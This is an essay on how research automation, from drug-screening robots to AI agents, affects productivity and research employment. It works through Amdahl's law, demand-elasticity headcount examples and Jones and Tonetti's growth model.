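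By 1995 drug companies had switched to screening compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found nothing worth taking into trials as a broad-spectrum antibiotic, one that kills many kinds of bacteria. Other companies had no more success. According to Scannell and colleagues, many compounds that blocked an isolated protein probably could not get into live bacteria or were pumped out again. They calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with r = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with r = 0.2. In the calculation above, their expected values are about 2.2 and 1.1. Both correlations are illustrative, since nobody measured them.

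The comparison is not quite fair to robotic screening, because a broad-spectrum antibiotic is harder to find than the narrower drug Domagk found, and the companies' libraries contained many compounds unsuited to killing bacteria. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had a narrow range of compounds to choose from, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with methods much like his.

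Screening robots worked well for hepatitis C, but only after people had built a good test. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could not grow it reliably in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, a team created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Some carry a gene that makes the cell light up while copying is under way. Companies could then screen huge numbers of compounds against the copying machinery in living cells, and the resulting drugs transformed treatment.

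Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry's tests got worse on average because the best ones led to good drugs and were then no longer needed. For example, tests on dogs predicted well which drugs would reduce stomach acid, according to the University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass*. Once good acid drugs were on sale, companies had little reason to run the tests again. Poor models of diseases such as Alzheimer's stay in use because they haven't produced a cure and researchers have nothing better. This explanation is plausible, but Scannell and Bosley call it a hypothesis. Their consulting companies paid for the 2016 paper, and Scannell's company has sold advice to firms that market disease models, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and they published their code.

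### Other reasons for the rising cost

Scannell arguably gives the most weight to competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, the drug stays just as effective, but its price often falls to about 10% of its former level. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A new drug has to beat them, which pushes companies towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. The same pressure takes good disease models out of use, so this explanation overlaps with the decline in predictive validity.

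Stricter regulation is another possible cause. The United States tightened its rules in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, and later drug scandals led to further requirements that regulators rarely relaxed. Companies also tended to respond to problems by adding money and staff. Scannell and colleagues listed these causes in 2012. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said that they were broadly right for 1950 to 2010, though the regulators' caution probably reflected what society wanted. Most people would not want to return to the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients much more freely.

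Part of the rise in cost per drug came from the habit of adding staff, which matters for any forecast about jobs. More researchers worked on each successful drug, and someone counting only researchers would have mistaken this for healthy growth.

The trend stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, although fewer patients are eligible for each new drug. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been about flat. Genetic tests have let researchers build good models of some cancers and rare diseases, which fits the argument about predictive validity. That doesn't rule out the other causes, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. None of these causes is a shortage of tested compounds, which was the problem the robots solved.

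### Research jobs in drug companies

In Medical Xpress' *Drug development crisis linked to bad technology choices, experts argue* (2016), Scannell described an industry that was "closing labs and firing scientists". For example, In Vivo Blog (2008) reports that Pfizer closed its research site in Ann Arbor, Michigan, at the end of 2007, and so lost several key members of the team that had discovered Lipitor, its cholesterol drug. Research jobs at PhRMA's member companies in the United States had already fallen from 83,077 in 2005 to 79,856 in 2006, even though the companies' research spending in the country rose by 9.7% that year.

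The robots probably did not cause these cuts. More than 1,800 of the 3,221 lost jobs were in winning approval for drugs or studying drugs already on sale, work that does not involve screening. In Vivo Blog listed slower growth in spending, ageing products and moves to cheaper countries as the likely causes.

Later counts are erratic. The trade newsletter Instrument Business Outlook gives 80,654 research staff for 2008, while PhRMA gives 69,707 for 2009. The survey covers only PhRMA's members, so a company joining or leaving could change the total by thousands. Some scientists may also have moved to smaller firms. According to the trade magazine GEN (2012), American bioscience employment, which includes many jobs outside research, grew 6.4% between 2001 and 2010.

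*The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures 2026* (2026), from the European industry's association, EFPIA, shows that research jobs grew in Europe. The last column divides the report's spending figures by its job figures.

| Year | Research jobs | Research spending (€ billion) | Spending per job (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 88,397 | 17.8 | 202,000 |
| 2010 | 114,283 | 27.9 | 244,000 |
| 2020 | 121,381 | 38.7 | 319,000 |
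| 2024 | 119,423 | 56.3 | 472,000 |

Between 2010 and 2024, spending doubled, partly because of inflation, while jobs rose by only 4.5%. Screening robots may have saved some jobs and removed others, but no figure from either continent isolates their effect.

Money explains the pattern better than technology does. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, and for decades growing profits paid for growing research budgets even as each research dollar produced fewer drugs. Returns on research began to fall around 2000, and by the time Scannell wrote, research spending exceeded profits. Faster screening had not raised drug output enough to protect research jobs when money became tighter.

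Screening made good disease models more valuable, but companies had weak reasons to pay for them. Managers can count the compounds they test, but they can at best make an educated guess about a model's quality. A company that builds a better model also struggles to keep the benefit, because competitors can copy the biological idea once early trials in patients confirm it. Scientists who know that a model is poor may keep quiet for fear of losing their programme. Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor models only produces wrong answers faster. People judging AI-generated research also face this difficulty.

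## When automating a task raises or lowers the number of researchers

Screening robots made testing cheap, but drug companies hired according to their budgets. Predicting how an agent would change the number of researchers requires knowing how many human hours each project still needs and how much demand for research rises when it costs less.

### The weak-link limit

Suppose a project takes a researcher 10 hours, 8 of them execution and 2 of them judgment. An agent that did the execution instantly and for free would leave 2 hours of work, so the researcher could finish five projects in the time that one used to take. If s is the share of the work that becomes instant and free, then

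greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

If execution takes 8 hours of a 10-hour task (s = 0.8), automating it can make the task at most 5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. An agent that made execution ten times faster, rather than instant, would leave 2.8 hours of work, a speed-up of about 3.6. Faster execution would bring the speed-up closer to 5 but never past it, because the 2 hours of judgment would remain.

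The limit rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is 2 when 50% of the work disappears, 10 when 90% does and 100 when 99% does. Small human steps therefore matter little early on but a great deal near the end. Once s reaches 1, the project is limited by something other than human time, such as the supply of computing or the time a cell culture takes to grow.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the idea to research. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

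The limit applies to output per researcher, so it doesn't determine how many researchers there will be. If each one produces five times as much, a laboratory could do five times the research with the same number of people, or the same research with a fifth of the staff.

### Headcount when people keep the judgment

If an hour of a researcher's time costs 1, the 10-hour project costs 10. Suppose an agent takes over the execution, using computing that costs 2, and the researcher still spends 2 hours on judgment. The project then costs 4. Each project needs a fifth as many human hours, which lowers headcount. But each project also costs 60% less, so people want more projects, which raises headcount.

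The size of the increase depends on demand elasticity, written e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity of research wanted when its cost falls by 1%. If e stays the same at every price, a cost 2.5 times lower multiplies the number of projects by 2.5^e, and

new headcount ÷ old headcount = 0.2 × 2.5^e

A fixed research budget corresponds to e = 1, because total spending stays the same whatever the price of a project. A budget of 100 used to pay for 10 projects and 100 hours of researchers' time. The same budget now pays for 25 projects, with 50 spent on computing and 50 on researchers, so headcount halves. At e = 2, headcount rises by a quarter. It stays the same near e = 1.76, where the number of projects grows fivefold and offsets the fivefold fall in hours per project.

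If the computing were free, each project would cost 2, and the budget of 100 would pay for 50 projects, which would use the same 100 hours of people's time as before. The break-even elasticity would then be 1. Any money that goes to machines has to come from extra demand or from researchers' pay.

The example keeps the wage at 1, which is reasonable only if laboratories can find more researchers at that wage. Training takes years, so at e = 2 they might not find the 25% more researchers they would want. Pay would then have to rise by about 24% to bring the number they wanted back down to the number available, so the agent would raise researchers' pay but not their number.

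Agents may also create work for people. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of existing tasks a displacement effect and the arrival of new tasks that suit people a reinstatement effect. They find that automation alone can reduce the demand for labour even as it raises productivity. They attribute slower American employment growth over the preceding three decades partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

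Suppose each agent-run project needs a new hour of supervision, so that people work 3 hours on it and it costs 5 hours' pay in total. With a fixed budget, headcount falls to 60% of its old level, compared with 50% without the supervision. At e = 2, headcount rises by 20% instead of 25%, because the extra hour makes projects more expensive and reduces demand. New supervision tasks like this protect jobs best where demand for research responds little to price. A new task that made the research more valuable would protect more jobs.

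We can't infer the value of e from the example. The growth in programmers after FORTRAN is consistent with a high e, though cheaper computers were also raising demand for programmers. For safety researchers, e depends on how companies and funders set their safety budgets.

### When the agent takes over the judgment

If the agent also does most of the judgment, a person needs only half an hour to check the result. Computing costs 2.5, so the project costs 3. Headcount becomes 0.05 × (10 ÷ 3)^e times its old level, which leaves it unchanged when e is about 2.5. The table gives headcount as a multiple of its old level.

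| Demand elasticity e | 2 human hours, computing costs 2 | 2 human hours, free computing | Half a human hour, computing costs 2.5 | No human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.13 | 25.00 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Break-even e | 1.76 | 1 | 2.5 | None |

At e = 2, demand that would have raised headcount by a quarter now leaves 44% fewer researchers. If people spent only 3 minutes on each project, headcount would break even near e = 3.9. The break-even point keeps rising as people spend less time on each project, but strong enough demand for research could still raise headcount, because every extra project takes a little human time.

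Once research needs no human hours, more demand for research no longer creates demand for researchers. Headcount is zero however cheap research becomes and however much of it people want, and all the extra demand goes to computing. This change would barely show in the cost of research or the amount produced, because cutting the last 3 minutes of human time saves almost no money.

Researchers could then find work only if they cost less than the agent. If the agent does the whole project for 2.5 in computing, a person who needs 10 hours for it would have to accept less than 0.25 an hour, a quarter of the old wage. A laboratory or a regulator could still keep some work for people by requiring a person to sign off on each result, however capable the agents were.

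In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones makes the same distinction with two occupations. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages in this way. AI could take over every task that Uber drivers do, and Jones expects their wages to fall. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to a note with the journal version of the essay. Jones finished the essay before the company made contact.

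### A model of science that keeps human judgment

The example assumes that some human hours remain, and so does the most detailed economic model of AI in science. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat judgment as the human ability that is hardest to reproduce and assume that it will stay hard for about ten years, though they don't rule out that AI will eventually match it. Their model can't be evidence that researchers will remain necessary, because it assumes that they will.

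Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. They multiply the productivities of the four stages together to get scientific productivity. In their running example, a team is looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. An AI model proposes molecules, each with a probability γ of working, and each scientist can run δ tests in a period. The team needs 1 ÷ γ tests on average to find a molecule that works, so it needs about 1 ÷ (γδ) scientists to do them all in one period.

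If one proposal in 50 works and a scientist can run 10 tests, the team needs five scientists. If better AI makes one proposal in 10 work, the team needs only one. Faster testing also shrinks the team. Better tools for finding questions and ideas don't change the team's size but let it make more discoveries. So the model predicts that the kind of help AI already gives in drug design will make teams smaller. The total number of scientists would then depend on how many more teams funders paid for, which again depends on demand elasticity.

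In an encouraging sign for hiring, a 2024 study by Cavalli found that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led specialist laboratories to hire more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. In the headcount example, hiring also rises when people keep an important part of the work and demand is strong. But laboratories that adopt a tool early may attract projects from their rivals, so they can grow without the field growing. AlphaFold is also a narrow tool, so biologists still decide which proteins matter.

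The ten-year assumption looks less secure. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from two or three examples. The best AI models scored about 9% in early 2024, and one reached 87.5% by the end of that year. Scores fell back to the low single digits on a harder set of puzzles in 2025, but by January 2026 the top systems had reached 54%, against 60% for individual people. Agrawal and colleagues expect a gap to persist across the full range of human judgment. Solving puzzles is a poor stand-in for choosing research problems, but scores have changed so fast that the assumption may not hold for ten years.

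### Weak links across the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti measure how weak links worked in the past. They model the American economy as a fixed list of necessary tasks. Firms use people or machines for each task, whichever costs less. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another, and is separate from the demand elasticity e. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Any value below 1 makes every task a weak link, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

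Computers provide some of the evidence for a low demand elasticity. A chip holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the share of private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Computing became much cheaper, but people did not buy enough more of it to keep its share from falling. If research behaved like computing has since 2000, its demand elasticity would be below 1, and cheaper research would mean fewer researchers even if computing were free.

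Under σ = 0.3, making a set of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is now the tasks' share of national income. Software is about 2% of the economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19%. The simple weak-link limit would allow 50%. The gain is smaller here because the calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged, while the researcher in the earlier example moved the saved hours into judgment.

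The same structure makes failures damaging. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) cites two figures from Jones and Tonetti's recent work. Making tasks worth 1% of the economy ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them ten times less productive cuts it by 68%. The weak-link formula gives the same 68% if σ is 0.2. The size of the loss depends heavily on σ, but the asymmetry applies to research too, where an agent that gets a necessary step wrong can harm a project far more than its speed helps.

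#### What the past growth figures show

Jones and Tonetti then split the growth in productivity, meaning growth in output that more workers and more machines can't explain, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks, plus everything else that affects productivity. Productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Over that period the baseline was about −0.1% a year, machines' share of income averaged 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while a person doing the same task would not.

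By the same method, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of the productivity growth since then. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did.

These numbers depend on knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no official source records that. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each one was automated. It put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the guaranteed gap between machine and human improvement would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

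Jones and Tonetti also need an assumption about which tasks are automated next. They assume that newly automated tasks take, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard. If the imaginary project followed this pattern, the 8 hours of execution would be automated before the 2 hours of judgment, as happened with compilers and sequencers. An agent that took over many quick human decisions, such as which of three experiments to run next, would be automating tasks that take little labour, so the historical estimates would be a poor guide to its effects.

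#### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which machines speed up the production of ideas, which then improve the machines. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In their model, income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some necessary tasks.

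The simulations also vary how many tasks are never automated. The table gives the long-run results if machines improve as they have in private business.

| Tasks that only people can ever do | Machines' share of income | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Falls to zero | Slows towards 0.5% a year |
| Shrinking towards none | Stays near 36% | Speeds up slowly |
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

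If people keep 3% of tasks, wages eventually make up all income, because machines make everything else so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing. If people keep no tasks, wages eventually make up none of it. This is the same qualitative change as in the headcount example. The three simulated economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so fitting the model to past data cannot tell them apart. Similarly, in the model in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), people and machines can be complements while the set of automated tasks stays fixed, but machines take over almost all production as the set expands.

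Jones and Tonetti's model has no researchers. Ideas come from spending general output on research, so the simulations describe wages and growth across the economy but don't directly describe research jobs. The estimates are also still changing. Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, gives a gap of 5 points between machine and human improvement and attributes about half of past growth to automation. The March version gives 3.6 points and 87%, and includes a warning that its numbers may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research published another version in November.

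### Whether automation will arrive faster

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks the growth Jones and Tonetti project is far too slow. He expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fast simulation in Jones's May slides, which use later figures than the March paper, reaches 13%. He argues that AI systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another about ten years ago, and that the industry data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect. He expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, and σ would no longer hold growth down to the pace of human workers. He says that Jones and Tonetti's model should produce growth like his forecast if it uses these assumptions.

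A rough calculation with their equations bears this out, with one condition. Once machines do every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines, so

output growth = machine improvement + growth in the stock of machines

Jones and Tonetti assume that a fifth of output goes into new machines, that 5% of the stock of machines wears out each year, and that the stock starts at 2.5 times annual output. The stock then grows by 0.2 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines also improve by 10% a year, the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 13%. Higher output allows more machines and research, and the research improves the machines. With full automation in 2030 and the model's starting values for everything else, growth passes 30% in about 2035.

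If machines improve by only 4.1% a year, the rate in private business, growth starts at 7% and reaches about 17% by 2040. McCluskey's forecast therefore needs both early full automation and machines that improve much faster than most have. McCluskey is right that the timing of automation strongly affects the result, but the model can't be used to find the correct timing, because Jones and Tonetti choose the timing when they set how good machines are at each task.

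McCluskey bases an early date on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and on similar trends in other benchmarks. Nearly all of this evidence concerns work on computers, and McCluskey infers that the trend extends to physical work. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed that they worked. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI abilities are exploding, but call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

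The model may also predict progress that is too slow for reasons unrelated to robots. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, although companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't allow AI research to speed up AI research in particular. Coey's point about bottlenecks suggests that scarce judgment may not protect research jobs. Jones observes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. The more a company pays for judgment, the more it stands to gain from automating it.

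The dispute over robots matters less for research done on a computer, which includes most AI safety research. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Tasks like these can slow economic growth, but they don't slow a project that consists of writing code, running experiments on language models and interpreting the results. Every step of computer-based research could be automated long before every task in the economy is, so a forecast of slow economic growth is weak evidence that research jobs are safe.

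## How general-purpose agents differ from earlier research tools

Programmers have worked with automation since FORTRAN and adopted AI agents unusually early, so both sides of the argument about research jobs use them as evidence. The economist DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, treats agents as the latest in a long line of code-writing tools. By DeLong's rough count, the workforce grew from perhaps 2,000 people wiring calculating and tabulating machines in 1935 to 80,000 coders in 1965, 500,000 programmers in 1995 and 2.5 million developers and programmers in 2025, while the tools improved enormously.

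### The case for continuity

In DeLong's account, the programmer's job changed as it grew. A programmer in 1995 mostly translated a fairly well-specified need into code for a machine that tolerated little error, and dealt with the rest of the firm through a requirements document and perhaps a meeting. A developer in 2025 joins ready-made modules together, keeps the result running, and is called when it fails. Each new tool took over some of the programmers' work, and they took on other work. DeLong expects agents to have the same effect, because a developer who asks for a function in plain words still has to review, test and take responsibility for the draft.

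DeLong builds on Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, who divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering something the team can answer for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. A version of the weak-link formula gives a rough idea of how much of the work was coding. If s is coding's share and coding became eight times faster, then

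1 ÷ (1 − s + s/8) = 1.3

which makes s about 26%. Instant coding would raise releases by only 36%. If agents write longer code than people do for the same feature, the real speed-up was smaller and coding's share was larger. Surveys that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put it anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will still have decisions to make as AI improves. Once agents can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use them to make it equally well, so people compete on harder decisions instead. But they also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that American software employment, though still growing, has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. If that continued for a decade, there would be about a quarter fewer software jobs than otherwise. The estimate leaves out self-employed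 developers, who may have made up some of the difference.

Researchers could spend the hours that earlier tools saved on other stages of the same project, on working out what to ask the machine for, or on tasks that the tool had created. They had years to adjust, and they still made the judgments themselves. People who expect agents to break this pattern argue that none of these conditions will hold. If they are wrong, agents differ from compilers only in degree and will save more hours of the same sort. If agents differ in kind, researchers will no longer have other research work to fill the hours they save.

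### Working across stages

Zhang argues that AI agents, the fourth wave of research automation, differ from the statistical packages, web scraping and text classifiers of the first three because they carry a project from one stage to the next. Stata returned a table, and a sequencing facility returned a string of letters. A person then had to decide what to do next, so researchers could spend the time they saved in one stage on another.

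Zhang's 26 research skills, which run on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, leave fewer of these gaps. A coordinating program takes a study through 18 phases, from a data safety check to simulated peer review, and stops at any of five checkpoints if the work falls below a minimum standard. If the simulated review calls for another statistical check, the program sends the request to an agent that writes the code, runs it and puts the result in the manuscript. Only requests that require something from outside the system, such as new data, go back to the researcher. A full run costs $5 to $15 in usage fees.

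Zhang also gives the best reply, which is that the researcher has to choose among the questions, designs and drafts the system offers. Zhang's impression, which is not based on measurement, is that getting from idea to submission becomes two to three times faster, which would leave a third to a half of the original time. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) cites a controlled study in which people and AI together produced the best scientific work and quality fell under full automation.

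However, researchers may not spend time on the choices they are offered. Zhang worries about people who accept the first suggestion without evaluating it. A laboratory under pressure to publish could cut the human hours in a project to almost nothing while a person still formally approved every stage.

### Accepting loose instructions

A compiler needs exact instructions. Writing these instructions was skilled work, and cheaper computing created more of that work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language, and plan their own steps towards them. Zhang's system, for example, can start from a broad hunch. It proposes several angles, searches the literature, and drafts a testable question, which five agents then criticise in roles such as methodologist and devil's advocate.

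The best reply comes from *No Silver Bullet*, a forty-year-old essay that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In it, the computer scientist Fred Brooks separated the accidental difficulties of software, such as clumsy programming languages, from the essential difficulty of specifying what the software should do. Better tools remove only the accidental difficulties. Narayanan and Kapoor add that FORTRAN, the business language COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would write their own software, and that "It never happened." The programming profession did keep growing, but their claim is overstated, since DeLong notes that people who are not programmers now do much of what used to count as programming.

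General-purpose agents accept loosely worded requests, but understanding them is harder. In *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a benchmark of 28 everyday problems with 171 scoring criteria, agents were weakest at inferring conditions that the user had implied but not stated. The test is small and nearly a year old, and newer agents may do better.

Suppose the safety researcher in the earlier example asked an agent, in one sentence, whether a model behaves worse when it can't tell it is being tested. The agent would have to decide what counts as breaking a rule and what ordinary office work looks like. If it made the office prompts longer than the exam prompts, she would have to notice, so she would spend some of the time she saved on instructions checking the agent's work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar in a dataset of coding sessions. Only 44% of the code that agents produced ended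 up in the users' saved work, and users asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. The developers had volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical.

### Doing the new tasks as well

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the case for continuity with earlier automation in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes how farm machines at first made farmers more productive and better paid, and eventually did nearly all of the farm work. The share of Americans working in farming fell from 90% to a few per cent, and workers moved to factories and later to offices.

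Displaced farmers found work in factories because farm machines couldn't do factory jobs, but Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat with AI. He argues that AI is coming to match the general range of human mental abilities, so it will also be good at the new jobs it creates. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the reinstatement effect would fail because the new tasks would no longer suit people better than machines. Amodei sells the technology, so his forecast is also good advertising, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

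Evaluating agents is a useful test case because agents created the job. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan says that every advance in AI ability creates demand for new evaluations in law, journalism and other fields, and that this work resists automation. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives some support. General coding assistants struggled to design an evaluation from an agent's code and activity records, because they had to choose what to assess as well as write the tests. But the study is itself an attempt to automate evaluation while the profession of evaluator is still forming.

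In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect automation to push scientists "up the abstraction hierarchy", from carrying out research to directing and overseeing AI delegates. They think today's AI scientists are better at recombining known ideas than at intuitive leaps, and that people must settle trade-offs and ethical limits. They cite Acemoglu and Restrepo in support of this shift, but that work describes new tasks that happened to suit people, and finds that such tasks have recently appeared more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues also ask where future experts would come from if juniors no longer learned by doing research.

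DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that some limits on research would remain even if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer. DeBardeleben concedes that such agents would also make it cheaper to select ideas and check results, but argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made and that only an institution can give someone the authority to accept a risk. In an imagined search for a new material, agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations cut them to 40, the programme picks six to make, and only two fit the instrument's schedule.

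People who prepare samples, run instruments and investigate odd readings could stay busy. Far fewer people would be needed to sign off on research unless demand for it were enormous, because one person can sign off on many projects. In research that needs no instruments, such as mathematics, signing off would be the only work left for people.

### Improving within months and running as copies

Amodei points out that jobs in the past often survived because machines left some tasks to people, such as loading a machine that makes widgets. AI companies, however, collect tasks that the current model fails and train the next one on them. Amodei says that companies fix nearly all such weaknesses quickly, often within a few months, including some that many people took for permanent, such as early image generators drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers.

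People retrain much more slowly than agents improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers' estimates that the complexity of the software benchmark tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would increase roughly 380-fold during a five-year doctorate. If a student enrolled when agents could do tasks that take a person an hour, by graduation agents could do tasks that take a person more than two months of full-time work. The trend may not last, and benchmark tasks are tidier than research.

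Agents can also speed up research because they can be copied. A company that trains a model can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a laboratory that trains a specialist gets only one. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents on its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. But copies add much more labour than variety. When Bisht and colleagues collected ten hypotheses from ten AI models instead of ten from a single model, the effective number of distinct hypotheses in materials science rose only from 2.9 to 3.6.

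Narayanan replies in the keynote that the pace of change depends on organisations. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around the fact that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it. Narayanan thinks the equivalent change for AI has hardly begun, even in software, and will take decades. Reliability has also improved more slowly than accuracy. Over about two years, models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their scores for consistency, robustness and similar qualities rose by only five or ten percentage points.

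Amodei answers that slow adoption "merely" buys time, since start-ups can displace firms that don't adapt. A young AI laboratory has no old factory to rebuild for a new technology, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to research there. But Amodei concedes that speed alone makes a transition painful without preventing recovery. Fortune (2026) reports that in May Amodei cited both the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, but cautioned that AI moves faster than earlier technologies. Speed would do lasting damage to research jobs if agents could also learn each new task before people finished training for it.

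### Learning judgment

People will still spend some time on every project as long as they are better than agents at choosing problems and judging results. Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing problems is fundamentally different from solving them, because it involves weighing theoretical significance, practicality, and a field's needs and resources in ways that are hard to specify formally. Their example is solid materials that carry charge in batteries. An AI system can design such materials for any property someone names, but battery scientists have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is holding the field back.

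Bisht and colleagues also argue that AI distorts the choice of research questions. Training requires quantitative data, so researchers who use AI drift towards questions with plenty of data and a clear score. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat the rest as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%.

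In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the specification problem by using citations in place of a written specification. They paired papers from the same field and year and marked the one with many more citations as better, which gave them 720,341 pairs. They trained a language model to reason about the two titles and abstracts and pick the better paper, rewarding it when its pick matched the citations. They then used this model as a judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

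The larger judge chose the more-cited paper in 83% of pairs published after its training data ended, although no one had stated what makes an idea good. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with journal rankings, using research pitches from eight fields. A machine may therefore be able to learn to choose good ideas even though experts can't write down how they choose them. To do so, it needs examples of good and bad choices and some record of how they turned out.

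Bisht and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend public reviews of papers and grant proposals as training data for scientific judgment. They also cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. If laboratories recorded their failures, some of the unwritten knowledge Zhang relies on could become training data too.

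However, citations are a poor record of good choices because they measure popularity, and relying on them risks the McNamara fallacy of judging by whatever is easy to measure. A judge trained on citations is like a drug test of unknown predictive validity, and using it to screen a million ideas would mostly find ideas that look citable. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan says more generally that AI does much better on tasks with a checkable answer, and that creativity is not one of them. Narayanan expects gradual change but makes an explicit exception for a break such as AI that improves itself, though only if it replaced the creativity of the whole research community and did more than automate the tuning of models.

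Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. But that software doesn't choose which problems to work on. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had been given about 4,000 open problems, all of which somebody had already thought worth solving.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

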